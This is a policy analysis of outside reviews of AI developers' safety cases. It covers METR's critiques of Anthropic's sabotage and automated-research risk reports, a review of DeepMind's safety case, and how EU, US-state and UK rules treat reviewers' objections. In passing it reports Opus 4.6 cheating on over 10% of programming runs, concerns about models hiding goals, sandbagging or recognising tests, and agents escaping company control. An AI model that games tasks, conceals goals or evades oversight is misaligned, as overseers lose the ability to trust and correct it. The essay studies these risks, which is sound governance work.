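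Anthropic sent a revised draft on 3 March, three weeks after the review began. In its second version of the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR removed two of its eight significant issues and six of its 15 minor ones. Anthropic could address both of the removed significant issues by rewriting. For instance, METR had asked it to spell out which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

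Most of the significant issues that stayed open needed new experiments to resolve. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, and METR rated this claim "uncertain" in both versions. METR expected the model to recognise artificial tests and thought Anthropic hadn't studied how this affects its behaviour. METR had also seen Opus 4.6 cheat in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks, probably over twice the rate of its predecessor, although METR says the comparison wasn't rigorous.

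A lack of time doesn't explain every open issue. METR wanted Anthropic to state that its argument would weaken if another major AI developer used Claude at scale, perhaps with poorer safeguards. Anthropic could have added this statement without running an experiment, but the objection stayed open too.

### The missing answer in a survey of 16 employees

The May review contains the fullest record of how a single concern developed. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could no longer measure the limits of its abilities. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff about whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

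At first, five of the 16 participants gave worrying answers. Three thought it likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted these five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In March, METR treated this as a minor issue. It said the summary overstated the result and that employees might have felt pressure to change their answers.

The May review began on 6 March, when Anthropic shared an unpublished supplement that included the survey questions and details of the follow-up. On 25 March, METR sent Anthropic an itemised list of its disagreements. The miscount may already have been on that list, and it was in the original review that METR sent on 27 April. Anthropic had disclosed in correspondence that one of the five people never directly answered the question by saying that the model fell short. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering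 something different" and counted the reply as a no.

METR called the published summary inaccurate. It proposed saying instead that one participant hadn't directly answered and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. It rated the miscount as a significant issue with the adequacy of information.

Also on 27 April, METR sent Anthropic an updated review that left out this issue because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text. The summary of the original review described a significant issue with how Anthropic presented the evidence, but in the updated review METR had no issues with the presentation. When it published both versions, METR (2026) said it would write a further update if changes in Anthropic's public revision materially affected METR's opinions.

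The edit would also leave the survey as weak as before. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would tick the same box as one who put it at 45%. METR also thought that staff might not judge such things well, since its own trials of AI's effect on programmers had made it sceptical of this kind of survey. The wording was not neutral either. The introduction described the survey as one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and the key question sat in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance".

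Even a perfect survey would not have resolved two significant objections. First, Anthropic had used the automation of AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields, such as biology, without arguing that AI research would be automated first. Second, it had considered only full automation. METR pointed out that progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran and analysed every experiment and people only chose the direction.

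### Why METR accepted a conclusion it thought unproven

METR said that, on the evidence in the original risk report alone, it would likely have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It agreed mostly because of evidence from outside the report. Its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate this research, and after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of science.

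METR scores rigour and agreement separately, so it can without contradiction agree with a conclusion and rate the argument for it as weak. In the same way, an examiner who knows from another source that a student's answer is right can still mark down a bad proof.

With each review, METR relied more on how models had behaved after release. In October 2025 it accepted Anthropic's conclusion mainly because of the evidence in the report, and partly because of experience with earlier models. In March 2026 it said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. By May, the months of public use were among its main reasons for agreeing at all. The May review covered a different risk, so the reviews aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern suggests that Anthropic was struggling to make written arguments strong enough for its newer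 models.

The lack of reported incidents since Opus 4.6's release is decent evidence that it can't automate a whole field of research, because if it could, one of its many users would probably have noticed within a few months and said so. It is much weaker evidence against sabotage, because a model that concealed its goals and waited for a better opportunity would also produce months without incident. The record after release therefore supports METR's agreement in May better than its agreement in March.

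A reviewer working before release would have no such record, though METR could still run its own tests. METR said that without the external evidence it would likely have asked for much more information, and would have graded some issues as critical if Anthropic hadn't provided enough. METR could therefore grade the same faults in the same survey as more severe before release than after it. A regulator would be mistaken to treat "no critical issues" in the May review as a guide to what METR would have said earlier.

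### What reviews after release can show

These reviews show that a developer can give outsiders confidential evidence and answer detailed questions, and that it will sometimes change its argument in response. They also give some idea of how long this takes.

| METR review | Time from first materials to final version | Issues in the earlier version | Issues in the later version |
|---|---|---|---|
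| October 2025 | About ten weeks | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor |
| March 2026 | Three weeks | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor |
| May 2026 | Just over seven weeks | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor |

Only the March review would have fit within the 30 days before release that the US government has been asking for. By then, METR already knew the format and Anthropic had written a similar report once before. The May review took more than twice as long, although it covered just one section of a risk report. These are elapsed times, and the reviewers may have been doing other work as well, so a team under pressure might go faster.

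The reviews can't show how either side would behave if a launch depended on the outcome. Anthropic had no product waiting on METR's answer, so it could spend weeks investigating an awkward question about reasoning traces, and it lost no sales by admitting the miscommunication. METR has never had to tell Anthropic that it rejects the main conclusion. Nobody knows whether a developer would hold back a finished model after such a rejection, or whether it would give the same access to a reviewer who seemed likely to reject its conclusion.

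### Who controls publication

METR works under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic checks each review before publication. According to the appendix to the May review, this check was mainly for removing sensitive information, and METR could have told readers if Anthropic had removed any. Anthropic removed nothing from that review. In March, METR had reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's.

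Anthropic also had a general power to veto publication of the March and May reviews. METR describes this as a feature of a process it is still piloting, and it wants future agreements to cover redactions only. METR's one protection was permission to say publicly, at any point, that it was reviewing the report. If Anthropic had used the veto, people could have noticed that an announced review never appeared, but they wouldn't have learned what it contained.

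Anthropic's veto makes the published record harder to interpret. All three reviews agree with Anthropic's conclusions, and Anthropic could have blocked at least two of them. There is no sign that it ever threatened to, and METR published plenty of criticism, including the statement that the evidence in the February risk report was inadequate. But a reader can't tell from favourable published reviews alone whether Anthropic would have allowed an unfavourable one to be published. The terms were looser in October 2025, when METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information and leave the conclusions alone. Anthropic made no changes to that review.

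Anthropic responded publicly to the 2025 reviews. Bowman and colleagues wrote that they largely agreed with both METR and the internal team, and that the reviews had led them to substantially revise their account of the threats. They did not endorse every concern, and wrote that more discussion and time could have settled some of the disagreements. They decided to publish without waiting for consensus on "potentially thorny empirical and conceptual questions".

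The reply is candid, but a regulator would need more. In the announcement, Bowman and colleagues don't say which concerns they reject or why, although they discuss some possible improvements in an appendix to their report. Their decision was also easier than a decision to release a model. They were publishing a document about models that customers already had, so leaving disagreements unresolved put nobody at additional risk.

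### A review from public documents alone

The six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case spent four person-months on it and had none of the access METR had. They also took a more adversarial approach, trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model would need both expert-level stealth and basic "situational awareness" (roughly, an understanding of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested) to cause severe harm. DeepMind then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short on these abilities.

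The reviewers criticized the first half of this argument most strongly. It depended on the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, and the reviewers found only a short paragraph of support for it, which they called an intuitive analogy. Besides the CrowdStrike outage, they cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which in 2012 installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. That loss doesn't meet the reviewers' own definition of severe financial harm, which is losses above $1 billion. The losses from the CrowdStrike outage do, and one good counterexample is enough to refute the premise.

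The reviewers weighed the test results using the method Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. They judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in real use. They chose not to quantify these judgments because the inputs would have been too subjective.

The reviewers also asked how long the safety case would stay valid. DeepMind, like its competitors, is trying to make its models more capable, and some of the skills behind stealth and situational awareness make a model more useful. The company is therefore trying to build abilities that would undermine its safety case. The reviewers wanted it to say what behaviour would show that the case no longer held.

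They gathered their main doubts into three counter-cases:

- *The tests can't bear the weight.* DeepMind hadn't shown that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming, several stealth tests overlapped, and watching what a model does on particular tasks can't prove that it lacks a dangerous ability.
- *Human oversight may not work on AI.* A model can act faster than an employee and produce more than anyone can check. Many copies can make the same mistake at once, and the people checking them get tired or come to trust the machine.
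- *Testing the product isn't enough.* Aviation and nuclear power also demand evidence about how a company builds its product and how it manages safety, and DeepMind's case offered none.

The third counter-case would apply to almost any AI developer today. The reviewers likewise attribute their findings in general to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind alone. They concluded that the safety case had important gaps as a basis for deciding to deploy the model. Unlike METR, they gave no view on how dangerous the model was.

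### What access changed

METR and the DeepMind reviewers studied different documents with different methods, so comparing their reviews can't isolate the effect of access. It is easier to check whether the reviewer needed private information to raise each objection.

Even a careful reader of Anthropic's published summary could not have known that one of the 16 people surveyed had never directly answered. The same goes for the training pressure on reasoning traces and the scan that failed on 4% of tasks. Someone inside the company had to look up these facts.

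The best objections to the logic didn't require inside access. Anyone who read DeepMind's paper could doubt that severe harm requires stealth, and anyone who read Anthropic's report could see that AI research might speed up dramatically before it is fully automated. An outsider without access can review the logic well and publish the review without the company's permission.

Access also changed how the reviewers spent their time. METR could ask when something was unclear, while the DeepMind reviewers mostly had to fill the gaps themselves. This was slow, but they thought it helped them understand the case and avoid being led by the developer's assumptions. Access also has a drawback for the public. When a private answer persuades METR to drop an objection, everyone else has to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, and METR often has to trust the company.

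### When the reviewer builds the assessment

METR has since tried assessing risk itself, without waiting for a developer's argument. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assesses the risk that AI agents inside a company could start operating outside the company's control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March. METR (2026) tested internal models, with access to their reasoning traces, and studied unpublished evidence. It asked what harm the agents could do, why they might attempt it, and whether they would have the opportunity. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which of their unpublished evidence METR might disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public report. METR also stated that, unless the report noted otherwise, none of the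 redacted information was important to its conclusions.

Building the assessment itself let METR avoid a weakness of the earlier reviews, in which the developer chose the question and METR mostly responded to the developer's answer. A reviewer who builds the assessment can include dangers the developer overlooked and compare several companies by the same standard. But the companies still took part voluntarily and controlled their own confidential information. And if METR identifies and weighs all the risks, the developer no longer has to make the case that its model is safe.

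## What do current laws require when a reviewer objects?

No AI law in the EU, California, Illinois or New York requires a developer to settle a reviewer's objections before releasing a model, and the UK has no dedicated AI law. Lawmakers have written almost nothing about what should happen between an objection and a release. Developers do have to publish or file some of the material a reviewer would want, and from 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to pay for a yearly outside audit.

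| | Must the developer file a safety case before release? | Must an outsider review it? | Must anyone write objections down? | Must the developer answer them? | Can an open objection stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) | Yes, if it signed the Code, though part can follow later | Usually, if it signed the Code | No, but the developer must pass on any available evaluator's report | No | Not by itself, but the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
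| California (SB 53, SB 813, AB 1405) | Only a published summary | No | Only in compliance audits, from 2029 | No | No |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Only a published summary | Only a yearly compliance audit, from 2028 | Only material breaches of the law | Only an employee's report of danger or lawbreaking | No |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Only a published summary | No | No | No | No |
| UK (voluntary testing) | No | No | No | No | No |

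### Whom the laws cover

California acted first with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the law covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

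New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, take effect in January 2027, although some of SB 315's duties begin a year later. The three laws share one template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Developers must write and publish their own safety policy and report on their models and on serious incidents. Illinois's main addition is the audit.

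The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act has imposed duties on developers of these models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

The Act describes the duties in a few lines, and an official Code of Practice from July 2025 gives the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that signs can rely on it to show compliance with the Act. One that refuses, as Meta did, has to show compliance to the Commission some other way.

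### What a developer has to file

Developers that signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter must give the Commission's AI Office a "Model Report" by the time they put a model on the market. In it, the developer must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case also wanted the company to describe such conditions.

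If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can meet the deadline with an interim version that contains the justification and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. Under the Act alone, a developer only has to keep technical documentation, including its test results, ready in case the AI Office requests it.

The American state laws require only a summary. Under Illinois's SB 315, a large developer must publish a "transparency report" before or when it deploys a new model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". California requires much the same, according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group. In Illinois, a developer can include this information in the system card, the technical document that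 companies already publish with a new model. The developer doesn't have to set out an argument or list the doubts about it, and nobody outside the company has to see the summary before customers get the model.

The summary also covers only some of the dangers that reviewers worry about. The Illinois General Assembly defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. METR's objection that AI research could speed up enormously before it is fully automated doesn't obviously fit this definition. Faster research might lead to such an incident, but the developer could reasonably leave the objection out of the summary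 until somebody shows how.

Another gap is internal use. Illinois counts a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to third parties, and not if those third parties mainly want it for research or evaluation. A company could therefore use a model on its own code for months without publishing a transparency report. It would have to send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but that summary is exempt from freedom of information requests, so outside experts would have nothing to object to.

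### Compliance audits and safety reviews

Illinois's auditor has to verify compliance, which is a different job from reviewing safety, so the audit does not supply the outside review that the other states lack. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's briefing, presents the audit as a move from transparency to verification.

An outside compliance auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own written policy, while an outside safety reviewer judges whether the model is safe enough to release. Suppose DeepMind's policy had required staff to test each model for stealth and to treat a low score as grounds for release. An auditor could confirm that staff ran the tests, recorded the scores and applied the rule correctly. DeepMind would pass the audit without anyone having asked whether a model needs stealth to cause severe harm,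 which was the reviewers' main objection. A developer with a safe model could also fail an audit because it published its policy late.

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer can require the auditor to read it on the premises and can restrict note-taking.

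There are two reasons to think that the audit might reach further into safety than this wording suggests. The section of SB 315 that the auditor checks also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's inaccurate summary of its staff survey is the kind of statement an auditor could examine under that rule. (Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, which might well have covered this one.)

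The other reason is a clause that lets Illinois accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own law. To qualify, the federal law must require audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks", with requirements at least equivalent to Illinois's. This suggests that some legislators thought their own audit covered the risk assessment itself.

Still, an auditor who follows the list of required contents will write mostly about compliance and internal controls, and doesn't have to give an opinion on whether the model is safe. Annual audits are also poorly timed for judging safety, because the auditor may first examine a model many months after its release, when the developer may already have replaced it.

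The EU's Code comes nearer to a safety review. Its signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to their own tests, unless they can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or they searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. A developer that can't find an evaluator must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is the only one of these rules that treats a missing review as a reason for more caution. But the evaluator's task is to test the model, and the Code doesn't require anyone outside the company to examine the argument that leads from the test results to the decision to release. Many of the most serious objections in the DeepMind and Anthropic cases were about that argument.

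### Verification in California

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts for the state, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. It warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" because companies can distort what the public believes, as tobacco companies did, and it considered independent verification necessary. SB 53 followed three months later without an audit requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without robust outside verification, the state might be able to enforce the law only against fairly egregious conduct.

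*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report published in November 2026, assesses SB 53 more favourably. It describes the law as a bargain. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. The report calls the law a critical first step, useful mainly because it produces evidence for later policy. It also concludes that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

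The description of the bargain seems generous about verification. The six main duties that the National Law Review lists under SB 53 require developers to write, publish or report something, or to give their staff a way to do so. The state can compare these documents with each other, and it can sue a large developer over a materially false statement. But it will usually need an incident, a whistleblower or an outside researcher to find out that a statement is false. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are therefore probably right that the ecosystem needs strengthening, and arguably most of the verifying has yet to begin. Carnegie discloses that one of the writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives developers' reports, and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI.

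On 9 September 2026, California's governor approved two further laws that move the state towards verification. The first creates state-designated auditors called independent verification organisations. The final text, on GovBuddy's *SB 813* page (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors apply and when they should lose the title. The agency must consider, among other things, whether an applicant can assess a model's risks and stay independent of the company that pays it.

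But the law states that nobody has to hire such an organisation, or undergo an audit, to release a model. A developer might still do so in case somebody later sues over harm from the model, because an auditor's use of a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case.

An earlier version of SB 813 covered both audits of compliance with state law and audits against an "advanced safety standard", according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. The second kind is much closer to a safety review. In the final text, a "covered AI audit" assesses only the internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law. The bill defines no other kind of audit, although the designated organisations must show that they can judge a model's risks.

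### Who has to write an objection down

From 2029, California's other new law, AB 1405, will bar anyone from selling or conducting a covered audit without registering with the state. Under the text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* page (2026), the auditor's report must describe, where appropriate, measures that would reasonably address each deficiency. It must also describe anything within the audit's scope that nobody assessed, and any "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access".

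That last requirement is the best rule on recording doubt in any of these laws. It would cover cases like METR's unverified estimates of Anthropic's computing power, where the reviewer found no fault but couldn't check the figures. Licensed accountants can instead follow their own profession's reporting standards if those cover the same subjects. The rule has two large limits. It applies only to compliance audits, so it may not cover a review like METR's, which asks whether a risk is low. And the auditor is required to report only to the company that commissioned the audit. AB 1405 makes the auditor keep the supporting documents for ten years, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state.

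Illinois makes more of the auditor's report public, but the report covers less. The auditor must describe any "material deviations" from the law, explain them and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain them as far as it safely can.

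State officials may not see much more of the report than the public does. SB 315 lets them request access to it, but the clause granting this right describes the report as "with redactions". Elsewhere the law exempts any *unredacted* copies in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to hold some. The ambiguity could matter a great deal, because the most serious findings about a dangerous capability also have the strongest security grounds for redaction.

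The documents that American developers must publish before release are not guaranteed to include an outside reviewer's objections. The transparency report must cover how far third parties were involved, but a developer could satisfy this by naming the reviewer and stating how long the review lasted. The developer must also summarise the results of every risk assessment conducted under its own policy. If that policy makes outside review part of the assessment, the summary should presumably include the reviewer's results. No court or regulator seems to have addressed this question yet, and a developer would avoid it by leaving outside review optional in its policy.

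The EU's Code is stricter and requires a signatory to include in its Model Report any available reports from its external evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The signatory doesn't have to endorse them. The AI Office would read the objections in the evaluator's own words. But the Code doesn't oblige evaluators to write a report, grade their concerns or mark which ones remain open. METR signed confidentiality agreements that let Anthropic veto publication, and a similar agreement might also keep an evaluator's report out of the Model Report.

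### Who has to answer

None of these rules requires a developer to reply to an outside reviewer. The Illinois auditor must explain each material deviation, which will often involve asking the company about it, but the company has no duty to respond to the finding or follow the recommendations. In the EU, a developer must supply information that the Commission formally requests, but it doesn't have to answer an evaluator who asks the same question.

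Employees get better treatment under SB 315, which requires a large developer to run an internal channel where staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report anonymously. A report qualifies if the employee believes in good faith that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act. The developer must then update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. Officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, apart from any whom the report accuses. The employee can also go to the Attorney General, and the developer can't retaliate.

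If the danger is grave enough, a member of an internal challenge team could use this channel after the company overrules their objection. An outside reviewer couldn't, because the protection covers only employees. Monthly updates are also of little use to someone who objects ten days before a launch, because the developer can release the model while it investigates.

### Can an objection stop a release?

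The American laws contain no procedure for holding back a model over a safety concern. From January 2027, Illinois will prohibit large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But this statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the penalty for failing to file it is $1,000 a day. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first breach of the Illinois Act's main safety duties and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The Act leaves remedies under other laws intact, so a court might conceivably block a release on some other ground.

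A reviewer's objection could become binding indirectly, through the developer's own published policy. A large developer must comply with that policy, and Illinois can fine it for failing to. The policy has to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy. If a developer wrote there that it would never release a model while an outside reviewer's critical concern remained open, that promise would become enforceable. But developers have an incentive to promise little, and they can change their policies. SB 315 gives a developer 30 days to publish a modified policy with a justification, so on the plain wording it could drop the promise, release the model and publish the justification afterwards.

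The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A reviewer's well-founded objection could then have been evidence that a release was unlawful. The amended Act instead follows California's SB 53 in requiring disclosure, and neither law requires an audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

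The European Commission has the strongest powers of any regulator here. It can demand documents and test the model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. Where it considers this necessary and appropriate, it can request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although this is called a request, a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making such a request, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer then offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding.

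The Act also gives one outside group, a panel of independent scientists, a formal way to start this process. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert must include the panel's facts and reasons. The Commission may then use its powers but doesn't have to. An evaluator hired by the developer has no equivalent right, even though they may know the model far better than the panel does.

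However, none of this requires a developer to wait for the AI Office to read its Model Report, let alone agree with it, before releasing a model. Signatories of the Code promise to go ahead only if the systemic risks are acceptable, but they judge this themselves. If an evaluator submitted a severely critical report, the developer could include it in the file, explain why it finds the risk acceptable and release the model the same day. The Commission could act only after the release, and if anyone could download the model, withdrawing it would not recover the copies already downloaded.

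### The UK's voluntary arrangement

In the UK, developers voluntarily give the AI Security Institute early access to their models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the UK is the only country outside the United States that sees almost every frontier model from the major Western developers. The Institute may therefore have better access before release than an American state with an AI law. But it has no statutory power to make a developer answer its objections or delay a launch, and a developer that disliked its findings could refuse to share its next model.

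The government can also threaten to legislate. Narayan told Reuters that ministers would consider binding rules if the voluntary system no longer protected the public. By then, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three companies' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. So far the government has kept to voluntary testing, backed by existing regulators who each oversee AI in their own field.

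### Possible changes

More audit duties seem likely in US states. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that California's two September laws are a first step toward later requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If legislators define what auditors examine as SB 813 does, the states will get more compliance audits, and objections to a developer's reasoning will still have no legal standing.

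A new federal law could supersede the current ones. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast essay written after the November 2026 elections, Wiblin says an AI bill could probably win the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. But President Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin expects that to be very hard without badly weakening the bill.

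Federal officials may already have more influence over releases than any state does, if their voluntary testing works as the licensing system *What Should Be Done* describes. None of the state laws gives a developer the right to see a federal tester's objection or reply to it.

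## What have AI developers agreed to do about reviewers' objections?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised in its safety framework to answer an outside reviewer's objections, or to hold back a model while those objections are unresolved. Anthropic has set out in some detail who its reviewers should be and what they may publish, while OpenAI has kept outside review optional. Since September 2026, both companies have also begun to let evaluators work inside the company. These evaluators can report what they find, but the reported terms don't give them the power to delay a release.

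### When Anthropic has to call in a reviewer

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. It promises to "work toward a practice" of having outsiders review these reports, which it calls an experiment. A review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge the report's conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research.

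A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress reaches twice the fastest pace sustained before AI did much of the research, and automation is plausibly a major cause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls "highly capable" a very high bar.

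The bigger difficulty is that Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and an outsider would want to review that decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but says those models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already.

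METR also studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the blogger thezvi's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase. That is about where Anthropic drew its line, so competent people could disagree about whether the company has crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in the same post, thought it had.

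Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item, reports, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic has since activated part of the policy. If that part is the research threshold, outside review is now required for any heavily redacted report, but a single second-hand account is weak evidence for this.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, can also request an outside review of a risk report, regardless of the threshold. It has had this power since 29 April, according to the log of changes in Anthropic (2026). It can request a review of the whole report or of particular sections, and Anthropic must then arrange one. However, the review may be private, and the policy doesn't specify who decides whether to publish it.

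The April change also gave the Trust the power to approve the reviewers, whom Anthropic selects after consulting its board. They need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, including the ways such tests can mislead, and they need reasons to be candid. Anthropic says, for example, that a team should not be a reviewer if its success depends entirely on AI companies continuing to work with it. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people may not have close personal relationships with anyone there.

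### What the reviewer sees and writes

Anthropic can withhold from reviewers only the parts of its report that the law forbids it to share or that it must withhold to protect its legal rights. It expects to spend "some time" answering their follow-up questions. It may also divide the report among several reviewers, as long as each section goes to at least one of them. This suits specialists, but it could mean that nobody outside the company sees how the whole argument fits together.

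Like METR in its earlier reviews, the reviewer has to assess the information, the reasoning and the redactions, and explain any disagreement with a key claim. The reviewer also has to recommend ways to reduce the risk further. Anthropic doesn't ask reviewers to grade their disagreements by severity or to list those still unresolved at the end.

Anthropic asks for a public written report. The reviewer may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. METR had weaker terms in March and May, when Anthropic could have vetoed its reviews entirely.

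### No duty to answer or to wait

Anthropic hasn't promised to respond to reviewers' objections. Its policy lists what each risk report must contain, including changes in the company's safety practices since the last report, but the list doesn't include a response to earlier reviewers.

Anthropic also doesn't have to wait for the outside review before deciding on deployment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report and decide what it means for deployment. They receive "any available external feedback", including any review that arrives in time. Normally, though, the board and the Trust see the report only after this approval, and outside reviewers may get it up to a week after that. Anthropic then asks for their comments within 30 days, so a reviewer could deliver a serious objection five weeks after the decision it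 concerns. Anthropic says it is working towards having the full review finished before the board and the Trust see the report, and may require this later.

Anthropic's risk reports don't coincide with its model releases. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the rules on outside review cover only the periodic risk reports. Customers could therefore use a new model for months before any outsider reviews the case for it.

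### What OpenAI has agreed to

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Under the framework, the company "may solicit" input from outside experts, including third-party evaluators, but is not required to. The framework does not specify who the experts should be, what they see or what they can publish.

Under its rules, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model if the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what might overturn that judgement, drawing on recommendations from its internal Safety Advisory Group and from outside experts "as available and appropriate". But OpenAI decides what counts as acceptable, and it doesn't specify the highest probability of harm it would tolerate. It could therefore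 record an expert's opinion that the risk is too high and still launch the model.

OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. By the same logic, a reviewer's unresolved doubt about a test could lead to stricter safeguards. This is less likely to work for the harms OpenAI understands least, because they have no firm thresholds. OpenAI describes most of its risk tiers for loss of control as exploratory, and it expects to deal with manipulation mainly by monitoring models after release.

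The framework also leaves unclear who could act on an objection. It mentions the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board only as one of two bodies that oversee material changes to the framework itself. OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of its separate Preparedness Framework for more on how the company governs deployment.

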